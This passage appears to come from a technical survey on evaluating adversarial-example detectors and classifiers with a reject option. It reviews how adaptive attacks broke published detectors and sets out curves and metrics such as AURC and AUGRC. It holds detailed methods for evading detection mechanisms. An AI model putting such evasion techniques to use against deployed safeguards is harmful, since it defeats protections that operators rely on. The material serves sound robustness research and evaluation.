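The evaluator should choose a stopping rule before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to stop early on their own defence or attack a rival's for longer. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. When gradients are available, attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although Carlini and colleagues mention a case that needed a million. They also advise using at least ten random starting points.

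Ten restarts may be far too few for a classifier whose accepted errors are hard to find. Suppose each restart has a 2% chance of finding an accepted error on a particular image. Eleven restarts would miss it 80% of the time, and 84 would still miss it 18% of the time. The evaluator would need 149 restarts to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

A practical rule is to apply the doubling test to the per-example worst case. The evaluator sets a tolerance, such as half a percentage point (five images in a test set of 1,000). They then double the number of steps, and separately the number of restarts, until neither raises the error by more than the tolerance. Next, they add an attack with a different objective, such as one that targets each wrong label in turn, or one that takes orthogonal steps instead of selective ones. If the new attack raises the error by more than the tolerance, they repeat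 the doubling with that attack included. Adding a different attack is essential because a badly aimed one can stop improving long before it reaches the true error.

The rule should apply separately to accepted errors and forced rejections, since an attack's results may settle quickly for one but not the other. It should also apply separately to each defence, because giving every defence the same number of restarts would favour those that need more restarts to break.

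Once an attack has produced a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold, the evaluator can save time by leaving that input out of further attacks. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for combining attacks, recommends spending the remaining computation on the other inputs. This is enough for a score at one threshold. For results at several thresholds, the evaluator has to keep raising the confidence of the wrong answers, because an image that passes at 60% may not pass at 90%.

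If time or money runs out first, the evaluator should publish the error before and after the last doubling. A rise from 30% to 36%, for example, would show that the search was still finding new failures when it ended.

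## What adaptive attacks did to published detectors

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly attacked detectors that had good published results, using methods designed for each one. Three re-evaluations cover nineteen detectors: ten in 2017, five in 2020 and four in 2021. A few made attacks noticeably harder or kept part of their claimed robustness, but most gave little or no protection. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent, but many of the detectors' designers checked the results and agreed with them.

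### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They rebuilt most of them, because the designers of seven of the detectors had not released their code. They first ran a strong fixed attack on the classifier alone. If a detector withstood it, they then ran an attack that took the detector into account.

The attacks had no perturbation budget. An attacker without a limit can always succeed eventually, so a 100% success rate alone is not very informative. The mean distortion, which is the average Euclidean distance between the clean image and the altered one, is more useful. It was 2.05 for an undefended network on MNIST. In the table, principal components are the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images, listed from most to least important.

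| Detector | What it relies on | Fixed attack | Attack aware of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | An eleventh class for attacked images | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues | A second network that examines the image | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | A second network that examines the classifier's internal signals | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 but rejects 28% of clean images | Distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
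| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Unusual values in the minor principal components | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only the major components |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | A classifier that uses only the major components | No separate result | Needs less distortion than against almost any ordinary convolutional network |
| Li and Li, hidden layers | Principal components of internal signals | Rejects 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
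| Grosse and colleagues, batch test | A statistical difference between two sets of images | Misses batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| Feinman and colleagues, density | Closeness to training images with the same label | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distortion on MNIST rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Feinman and colleagues, dropout | Agreement between randomly altered copies of the network | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; distortion on MNIST rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
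| Li and Li, blur | Blurring the image before classifying it | Corrects 80% of weak attacks | No extra distortion |

Under the fixed attack, the extra-class detector missed 1.5% of digits but labelled half of those correctly, so fewer than 1% became accepted errors. Its designers had not claimed it worked on CIFAR-10, where it had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of even the fixed attacks.

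Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simple attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. It caught only 81% of examples from a stronger attack that also took no account of the detector, and it had to reject a very high share of clean inputs to do so. Part of the drop may be due to Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation, since they found the detector very hard to train and reported the best version they could produce.

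Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, where the pixels around the edge of an image are almost always exactly zero. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly, and the change shows up in the minor principal components. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, so the difference between clean and attacked images disappears.

The two detectors by Feinman and colleagues held up best. On MNIST, beating them took enough distortion that people begin to notice something wrong with the digit. The density detector failed completely on CIFAR-10, where, by its measure, 80% of attacked images were more typical of their new label than the original images were of theirs. The dropout detector did better there. Beating it took about five times as much distortion, but the altered photographs still looked the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten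 they had not completely broken.

Their first adaptive attack on dropout combined the classifier and the detector into a single function. This had worked on other detectors, but the dropout defence still caught 60% of the attacks. They then attacked many randomly altered copies of the network at once, so that all the copies would agree on the wrong label, and the success rate rose to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attack, dropout would have looked like a partly effective defence.

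### Five detectors whose designers had tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, testing defences with adaptive attacks had become normal. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Their designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. Under the paper's attacks, all thirteen were substantially less robust than claimed, including the five that can reject an input.

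Roth and colleagues built a detector that compares a network's class scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies of it. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the usual attacks are detectable because some produce far more confidence than a clean image would, while others stop so close to the boundary between two labels that a little noise changes the answer. Roth and colleagues' own adaptive attack made the wrong label resistant to noise but left the confidence abnormally high.

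The new attack altered images so that their class scores matched those of a clean image from another class. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. When the attack also accounted for the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, which is lower than the share of clean images the detector rejects. Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack.

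A detector by Hu and colleagues requires an input's label to survive random noise, but a short attack must also be able to change that label within a set number of steps. These requirements conflict, which makes the detector harder to fool with a single objective. In their own attack, the designers tried to meet both by adding four objectives, with almost no control over their relative weights. Their code also left out a standard step that keeps each update the same size, so the attack barely changed the input whenever the network was confident.

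Their results already contained one clue, a large gap between two similar attacks. With a budget of 0.1, an attack using the most common objective succeeded 8.5% of the time and one using a closely related objective succeeded 32% of the time, although the two usually differ by a few points at most. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the clean image for a point that passed both tests. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and the detector caught none of the attacks on either.

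Li and colleagues' generative classifier combines three networks, random sampling and a rule that rejects unusual class probabilities. In the designers' tests, attacks with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST did not reduce accuracy to zero, which should have raised suspicion because a change of 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in the classifier's score mattered much. Their attack on that term alone, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, reduced accuracy below 5% on both datasets. The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though they were not designed to evade it.

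An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each altered image succeeded in about 90% of attempts, but the classifier's randomness also made it mislabel clean digits in 5% to 10% of attempts. With the randomness fixed, the attack succeeded every time on MNIST too.

The only detector outside image recognition, by Yang and colleagues, protects a speech recogniser. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and rejects the recording if the result does not match the start of the full transcription. Yang and colleagues had tried almost the right attack, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on the changes. That pointed to a mistake somewhere, because an unlimited attacker could replace the whole recording. Yang and colleagues had not released the attack code, so Tramèr and colleagues could not confirm the cause,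 but their own version of the attack always produced the chosen transcription and passed the detector. The median of the largest change to a recording rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

The system by Yin and colleagues, which has one detector per class, was the most robust. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to withstand their attacks. Yin and colleagues had tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. This wasted much of the perturbation budget, because only the detector for the predicted class decides whether the system accepts the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, which reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% with a budget of 8/255 and 5% of clean images rejected.

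The accuracy of a second version of the system, which uses the detectors themselves to choose the label, fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of attack steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so these figures are probably close to the true values. Ordinary adversarial training achieves an accuracy higher than 37%.

### Four more detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four recent detectors with the selective and orthogonal methods. The honeypot defence builds weaknesses into the network and flags images that exploit them. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal signals. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of another classifier that receives a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector adapts methods for finding messages hidden in pictures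 to detect disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen wrong label and passed the detector. Each figure is the better result of the two methods, except for steganalysis, which was attacked only with the orthogonal method.

| Detector | Success in earlier tests | Budget 0.01, 5% of clean images rejected | Budget 0.01, 50% rejected | Budget 0.031, 5% rejected | Budget 0.031, 50% rejected |
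|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger budget, about 8/255, every attack succeeded when the detectors rejected 5% of clean images. Even rejecting half of all clean images, which would make most systems useless, stopped fewer than half of the attacks at this budget. Rejecting half helped more at the smaller budget, where Dense Layer Analysis blocked 56% of attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues report in their text that attacks on the honeypot defence succeed more than 99.9% of the time even when it rejects half of clean images, but they list 92% to 93% in their table.

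The honeypot defence's designers might have been confident because it detected a fast gradient sign attack so well. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 99.4% of the time. Under the new attack, its ranking was worse than chance.

The steganalysis result is slightly less direct because the designers' code was hard to use, so Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. They were testing whether relationships between neighbouring pixels can reveal an attack, which does not depend on that stage. The original detector might still have given somewhat different figures.

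### Confidence-calibrated training and the detectors it beat

The two detectors that Stutz and colleagues compared with their own method did even worse on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. One measures how far the network's internal signals are from the average for each class (the Mahalanobis distance), and the other estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around the image (local intrinsic dimensionality). With a budget of 0.03 and 1% of correctly labelled clean images rejected, the detectors' conditional robust errors were 94.1% and 99.0% respectively, so a more specialised attack could have raised them only slightly.

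Stutz and colleagues' own method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, had a much lower error of 68.4% in the same test. Its main selling point was that it would also reject perturbations larger than those used in training. Chen and colleagues checked this with Stutz and colleagues' attack and with their own stronger one, which targets each wrong label separately. The table gives the robust error with detection on all three datasets:

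| Test | Stutz and colleagues' attack | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, budget 0.3 (as in training) | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, budget 0.4 | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SVHN, budget 8/255 (as in training) | 35.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, budget 16/255 | 37.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 (as in training) | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, budget 16/255 | 61.8% | 91.2% |

Doubling the perturbation budget on SVHN raises the error of Stutz and colleagues' method by less than two points under the older attack, as they had hoped, but by 36 points under the newer one. The method's apparent protection against larger perturbations on SVHN and CIFAR-10 therefore came mostly from the weakness of the older attack. Much of the claimed protection holds on MNIST, where the method had an error of 24.5% at the larger budget, compared with 100% for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold.

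The two columns of the table are comparable because only the attack differs between them. The published 68.4% is not the "before" figure for the table's 72.3%, because Stutz and colleagues used a slightly smaller budget, a different score, a stricter limit on clean rejections (1% instead of 5%) and a combination of seven attacks.

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own defence, which rejects an image if a small change alters its label. With an adversarially trained classifier underneath, the defence had an error of 43.3% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Like the original figures for the broken detectors, this one comes from the defence's designers, and a better attack might raise it. But the adversarially trained classifier limits the damage in a way that an ordinary network would not. Its error without any rejection was 52.4%, so even an attack that always got past the rejection rule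 would probably leave the system only slightly worse than that.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some designers have recently published much weaker results for their own detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. When an attack targeted the classifier and detector together, the detector used alone had a robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4%, with 5% of clean images rejected. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported a bypass rate of 57.23% for their verifier. They advise reporting how often the attack fools the classifier, so that readers do not mistake a weak attack for a good detector.

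The true figure for *A Few Large Shifts* may be lower still. Its attack uses a weighted sum of the two objectives, with three choices of weight. Bryniarski and colleagues found this approach unreliable. A second, gradient-free test allowed only 1,000 queries and targeted the classifier's output instead of the detector. *GeoDetect* (2026), which describes a detector for models that connect images with text, uses a selective attack that balances fooling the model against evading the detector.

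Detectors built on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, have a similar weakness when used to identify AI-generated pictures. These detectors have a diffusion model reconstruct the picture, then examine the result. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that they do well on unaltered pictures but are highly vulnerable to an attacker who follows the gradients through the reconstruction and the detector together. The attacker here wants a generated picture to pass as real, so there is no separate classifier to fool, but the finding shows that a large, computationally demanding reconstruction step is not in itself an obstacle to gradient attacks.

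### Why the original figures were too high

In 2017, the most common fault in evaluations of new defences was the lack of an adaptive attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Many of the early fixed attacks were also weak.

Most of the later failures came from a poorly chosen attack objective. Before running an attack, an evaluator can check whether fully achieving its objective would produce a wrong answer that the classifier doesn't reject. The designers' own attack on the second version of Yin and colleagues' system fails this check. Its objective is to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising every class's score equally, and the right class would still score highest.

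Reusing an attack that broke an earlier detector can make a new detector look more robust than it is. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Testing against an old attack is therefore a useful first check, but withstanding it is poor evidence that a new detector is robust.

Fewer of the failures came from putting too little effort into the attack, though this probably contributed to the low error that Stutz and colleagues' attack found. More steps rarely make a badly aimed attack succeed, and they made little difference against Yin and colleagues' system once the attack was aimed properly.

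Attacks on the steganalysis detector lacked usable gradients until Bryniarski and colleagues replaced its count of pixel differences with a smooth version. Carlini and Wagner had a related problem with the dropout detector. Their first attack failed because the detector computed its uncertainty score from the network's probabilities instead of its logits.

Mistakes in the attack code can also look exactly like robustness. One probably made the speech detector seem more robust than it was. Results that should be impossible, such as an unlimited attack that sometimes fails, can reveal these mistakes.

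### How defenders can reply

Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who don't have the detector's parameters, as real attackers may not. These limited-knowledge attacks on MNIST were made on a substitute model. They succeeded 98% of the time against both an undefended classifier and the extra-class detector, with mean distortions of 5.1 and 5.3 respectively.

Secrecy helped, because 5.1 is about two and a half times the distortion an attacker needs with full access, and more than he needed against any of the detectors. But nearly all of the benefit came from hiding the classifier, and the detector added only 4%. When the attacker knew the classifier and only Metzen and colleagues' detector was secret, 84% of attacks still succeeded. Increasing the distortion by 28% raised this to 98%, and the images still looked unchanged. Against the density detector, an attacker with his own 5% of the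 training data did as well as one with full access.

Some designers also weaken the attacker in a smaller way. In one of *GeoDetect*'s tests, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector and how it calculates its score, but uses a different batch of clean images than the detector does. This test is reasonable for an operator who can keep that batch private, but it does not support a general claim of robustness.

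One could also defend a detector on the grounds that it makes attacks harder, even if it cannot stop them. This is a fair defence of dropout and the density detector on MNIST, where the attacker had to make changes large enough for people to start noticing. It is weaker on photographs, because dropout multiplied the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 by five, but the changes were still too small to see. Even visible changes may not matter to the attacker if no person looks at the images.

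Designers may also say that the critics attacked a poor copy or a faulty implementation. This objection has some force against the 2017 study, where the critics rebuilt seven detectors, and against the steganalysis result. It is much weaker against the 2020 study, because Tramèr and colleagues used code from the designers and offered them the altered inputs, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences agreed that the attacks worked. The designers of the honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis also confirmed Bryniarski and colleagues' results.

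A broken detector may still rest on a useful idea. Hu and colleagues' detector counts how many steps an attack takes to change a label, and it used the same unusual attack routine for this as its designers used in their tests. The designers said this was intentional, but Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the standard routine. They do not claim that the techniques they broke have no merit, but they say that anyone who proposes an improved version needs to test it with a strong adaptive attack.

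The most promising response to these attacks is to add the detector to a classifier that is already robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that their attack on Roth and colleagues' detector would probably fail on an adversarially trained network, because it is hard to make such a network give one image the class scores of another. They leave open whether a different attack would succeed. Yin and colleagues' system, which kept more of its claimed accuracy than the other four in that study, uses adversarially trained detectors, but it was still less accurate under attack than an ordinary adversarially trained classifier with no reject option.

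## Drawing accuracy–rejection curves under attack and summarising them

The error rates in the earlier sections each describe a classifier at one threshold. An operator who hires more clerks to review rejected inputs can set a stricter threshold. A curve shows how the classifier would perform at each threshold. Many papers reduce the curve to a single number to rank methods, which is convenient but discards much of what an operator needs to know.

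### What the curves plot

Four kinds of curve are common:

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy–rejection | Share of inputs rejected | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
| Risk–coverage | Share of inputs accepted (coverage) | Error on accepted inputs |
| Detector's ROC curve | Share of clean inputs rejected | Share of attacked inputs rejected |
| Success–failure | Share of clean inputs accepted and labelled correctly | Share of inputs that an attacker can turn into accepted errors |

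To draw an accuracy–rejection curve, the evaluator sorts the test inputs by certainty score, rejects the least certain first, and recalculates the accuracy on the rest after each rejection. The risk–coverage curve presents the same information as error against the fraction of inputs answered. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, plot one for a network on clean CIFAR-10 images. The network's error is about 5% when it answers every time and about 0.5% when it answers only the 80% of inputs it is most certain about.

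Both curves divide by the number of accepted inputs, so they don't show how many correct answers the rule has rejected. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the error rate on accepted inputs the selective risk and propose an alternative, the generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs. In the 1,000-input example, the selective risk on clean inputs is 40/940, or 4.3%, and the generalized risk is 4.0%. Unlike the selective risk, the generalized risk never falls as coverage grows.

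A risk–coverage curve also leaves out the threshold, which matters a great deal under attack. If an attack lowers every certainty score by the same amount, the inputs keep their order and the curve does not change, but a deployed classifier with a fixed threshold may reject everything. If the attack raises every score by the same amount, the curve is again unchanged, but the classifier may accept every mistake. Drawing the curve on attacked inputs amounts to resetting the threshold after seeing the attack. An evaluator can correct for this by marking the point on the curve that corresponds to the threshold chosen on clean inputs.

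A detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures how well it separates attacked inputs from clean ones, so an attacked input that passes the detector counts as a miss even if the classifier then labels it correctly. Some papers instead draw an ROC curve for separating wrong answers from right ones. The two curves have the same name but can give very different results for the same system, so a report should state which one it uses.

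Ian Goodfellow and others proposed the success–failure plot in 2019 for classifiers with a confidence threshold. Both axes are shares of all test inputs, so rejecting more inputs cannot shrink the denominator. The 1,000-input example is the point at 90.0% success and 27.5% failure. Such a point bounds robust error with detection, which is at least the larger of the failure rate and the share of clean inputs without a correct accepted label (10.0%), and at most their sum. In the example, the bounds are 27.5% and 37.5%, and the true value is 30.0%. The plot does not show the 300 inputs on which an attacker can force a refusal but not an error.

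### Attacking every threshold at once

The most damaging perturbation of an input can change with the confidence threshold. Suppose an attacker can make the classifier mislabel an image with confidence of up to 70%. At a threshold of 60%, the worst result is an accepted error. At 90%, the worst result is a refusal, which probably requires a different perturbation. An evaluator who runs an attack at one threshold and reuses the same perturbed images at all the others will therefore underestimate the error at some of them.

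Rerunning the attack at every threshold solves this but is expensive. A cheaper method is to look for three numbers for each input: *s*, the certainty score of the clean version; *w*, the highest score of any allowed version that gets a wrong label; and *l*, the lowest score of any allowed version. If no version gets a wrong label, *w* counts as lower than every threshold. The classifier accepts scores of at least *t*, so these numbers determine three of the four scores at every threshold:

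| Score | The input passes at threshold *t* if |
|---|---|
| Accepted-error rate | *w* < *t* |
| Robust error with detection | *w* < *t* ≤ *s* |
| Standard robust error | No version gets a wrong label, and *t* ≤ *l* |

The middle row needs no separate check that the clean label is right. If that label is wrong, the clean input is one of the mislabelled versions, so *w* is at least *s* and no threshold can satisfy the condition. Computing conditional robust error also requires the highest score of any version, whatever its label.

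Robust error with detection can fall and then rise as the confidence threshold increases. For example, a classifier might label an image correctly with 95% confidence, while an attacker can get it mislabelled with at most 70%. At thresholds up to 70%, the classifier accepts the attacker's wrong answer, and above 95% it rejects the clean image. Both are errors under this metric, so the image passes only at thresholds above 70% and up to 95%.

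When a classifier rejects inputs using a confidence threshold, an attack that maximises confidence in a wrong label searches directly for *w*. Stutz and colleagues also use this objective during training. Attacks on a separate detector often stop once the input passes the threshold, so they find *w* only if the evaluator keeps them running.

An evaluator who instead reruns the attack at each threshold can check the results for consistency. A wrong answer that passes a strict threshold also passes a lenient one, so the true accepted-error rate can't rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If the measured rate does rise, the attack at the lenient threshold was too weak, and the evaluator should add the successful images from the stricter threshold to the results for the lenient one.

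### Reducing a curve to one number

The most common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Sort *n* test inputs from most to least certain and let *e*ₖ be the number of errors among the first *k*. Then

AURC = (1/n) · Σ eₖ/k

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *n*. This is the average selective risk over every possible coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets it as the error to expect on accepted inputs if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random.

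Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, which replaces the changing denominator with a fixed one:

AUGRC = (1/n) · Σ eₖ/n

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the score orders a randomly chosen pair correctly. In the version that compares right and wrong answers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower certainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Coverage at fixed risk is the largest share of inputs the classifier can accept while keeping its selective risk below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

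Take five inputs, ranked from most to least certain, with errors at ranks 2 and 5. Now suppose an attacker changes the certainty scores but none of the labels, and lifts the two errors to ranks 1 and 2:

| Inputs accepted | Selective risk before | Generalized risk before | Selective risk after | Generalized risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
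| 3 | 33.3% | 20% | 66.7% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 29.7% | 20% | 71.3% | 36% |

Accuracy is 60% both before and after the attack, but AURC rises from 0.297 to 0.713 and AUGRC from 0.20 to 0.36. AUROC falls from 0.67, where four of the six pairs are in the right order, to 0. With a risk limit of 30%, the classifier could accept four of the five inputs before the attack and none afterwards. Before the attack, selective risk exceeds 30% when the classifier accepts two or three inputs but falls below it again at four, so the evaluator has to check every coverage to find the largest one that meets the limit.

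AURC weights errors at the top of the ranking much more heavily than AUGRC does. With 10,000 inputs, an error at rank 1 adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC. The two metrics can therefore disagree about which of two rankings is better. In the five-input example, errors at ranks 1 and 5 give an AUROC of 0.5, an AURC of 0.497 and an AUGRC of 0.24. Errors at ranks 2 and 3 give 0.33, 0.413 and 0.28. Higher is better for AUROC and lower is better for the other two, so the first ranking is better by AUROC and AUGRC but worse by AURC.

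Traub and colleagues consider AURC's weighting a flaw. They argue that because selective risk is the chance of error once the classifier has accepted an input, it suits a single known threshold and should not be averaged over all thresholds. They compared 13 certainty scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the ranking substantially on five of them. Their argument is convincing for general comparisons, but AUGRC may give too little weight to an error at rank 1 for an operator who answers only on the most certain 1% of inputs.

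AUGRC has another advantage, which is that it splits neatly into two parts. For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy *a*,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Only the second term remains when the ordering is perfect, and the first is the penalty for ranking errors too high. For the five-input example, the formula gives 0.16 and 0.32 instead of 0.20 and 0.36. The difference of 0.04 comes from averaging over only five thresholds and would be negligible with 10,000 inputs.

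### Why an area cannot give a robust error

Suppose one detector catches 95% of attacks without rejecting any clean inputs, but can't catch the remaining 5% unless it rejects everything. Another catches no attacks until it rejects 5% of clean inputs, then catches them all. Both have an ROC area of 0.95, but if the operator can reject only 1% of clean inputs, the first misses 5% of attacks and the second misses them all.

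Even the full ROC curve would not be enough to compute Tramèr's robust error with detection, which counts failures on clean inputs together with accepted errors under attack. The evaluator has to know whether these failures fall on the same inputs, but an ROC curve treats the clean and attacked images as two separate groups. Most ROC curves also use one fixed set of attacked images at every threshold, instead of the most damaging versions for each threshold.

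An area also gives most of its weight to thresholds that few operators would use. Settings that reject at most 5% of clean inputs take up a twentieth of the width of the ROC plot, while half the weight in AURC comes from settings that reject more than half of all inputs. Traub and colleagues defend summaries over all thresholds, arguing that the developer of a general method doesn't know which threshold people will choose and that a result at one setting can mislead. This is reasonable for choosing between certainty scores early in development, but someone judging a defence usually knows the range of acceptable rejection rates and can learn more from the errors at 1% and 5% rejection than from any area.

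### Attacks that change certainty but not labels

Like the hypothetical attack in the five-input example, Galil and El-Yaniv's attack makes a network less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones without changing any label. It first calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's confidence in its current label. It then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that reduces confidence if the label is right, or in the direction that increases it if the label is wrong. If this step would change the label, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step keeps the label the same, it leaves the image unchanged.

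Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with full access to each network. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy, gives the AURC when every wrong answer ranks above every right one, which is about *e*(1 + ln(1/*e*)) for an error rate of *e*.

| Network | Accuracy | AURC, clean | AURC, ε = 0.0005 | AURC, ε = 0.005 | Worst possible AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
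| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| Ten ResNet50 networks combined | 77.8% | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.556 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| EfficientNetB0, adversarially trained | 76.6% | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.570 | 0.574 |

At the larger budget, the attack almost completely reversed the confidence ranking, placing wrong answers above right ones. If EfficientNetB0 had answered only the 20% of inputs on which it was most confident, almost all of its answers would have been wrong.

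The attack worked equally well against SelectiveNet, a network that learns its own rejection rule. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 64.8% of images and mislabelled 0.12% of those. Under the attack, with coverage held at the same level, the error on accepted images rose to 7.96%. The network mislabelled 5.17% of all images, so at that coverage the error could not have exceeded 7.98% (5.17/64.8). Nearly all the mislabelled images were therefore accepted, which made the reject option useless.

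At the larger budget, the average change to ResNet50's images was only about 0.0022. This is little more than half the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, so saving the images in an ordinary file would probably undo part of the attack. The attack also worked with larger changes when Galil and El-Yaniv simulated an attacker who sees only the network's predicted labels and calculates the changes on ten other networks. With ε = 0.05 and an average change of about five brightness steps, ResNet50's AURC rose to 0.457.

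In these tests, a larger ε sometimes did less harm. At coverages above 60%, the VGG16 network's selective risk was higher at ε = 0.005 than at ε = 0.05. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the true worst case can't be less harmful. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that their single large step may overshoot and that several smaller steps might fix this. With a single-step attack, an evaluator should try several step sizes at each coverage of interest and keep the most harmful result.

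They also conclude that adversarial training gives no significant protection, but the evidence is weak. The adversarially trained network had half the AURC of the ordinary one at ε = 0.0005 and lost its advantage only at 0.005. They also tested only one such network, trained with a method intended to improve ordinary image recognition, so the result may not carry over to the top networks on RobustBench.

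The attacker needs to know which answers are wrong, or have a good substitute such as a more accurate model. Some attackers don't need this knowledge. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a medical system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are enough for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge could raise the uncertainty for every patient. The paper also describes an attack that makes a network confident about inputs that belong to none of its classes. None of the four robustness scores covers these inputs, because they have no correct label.

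Galil and El-Yaniv argue that an attacker is less likely to be noticed if the predicted labels stay the same. In their example, a lender approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay, and an attacker trying to bankrupt it raises the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The lender monitors accuracy, which doesn't change. But a real lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and the attack increases the error in that group. The lender would therefore notice eventually, though perhaps only after losing the money.

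An attack restricted in this way is weaker than the ones in earlier sections because it can't create an accepted error from an input that the classifier labels correctly. In the 1,000-input example, the classifier already accepts 40 mislabelled inputs and rejects another 30. The attack could at most get those 30 accepted too, for an accepted-error rate of 7.0%, compared with 27.5% for an attacker who can also change labels. A search for *w* on every test input already covers those 30. The drop in certainty on correct answers affects only a score that penalises refusals.

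### A 2026 benchmark of robustness and uncertainty

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) measured how well adversarially trained networks rank their own answers. They compared their new training method with six existing ones, using two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network from scratch with three random seeds and each of four kinds of data augmentation, which varies the training images by cropping, masking or distorting them. They tested the networks on clean images, images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and images altered by AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Their main summary measure is AUGRC, multiplied by 100 in the figures below.

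They found only a weak link between accuracy and AUGRC when they averaged each over clean and attacked images. Their main example is IKL-AT, a method that penalises a network when its outputs on clean and perturbed images differ. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than standard adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). Another method had almost the same accuracy as standard adversarial training, 68.07%, and an AUGRC of 8.02. Their own method did best on both measures, with an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52.

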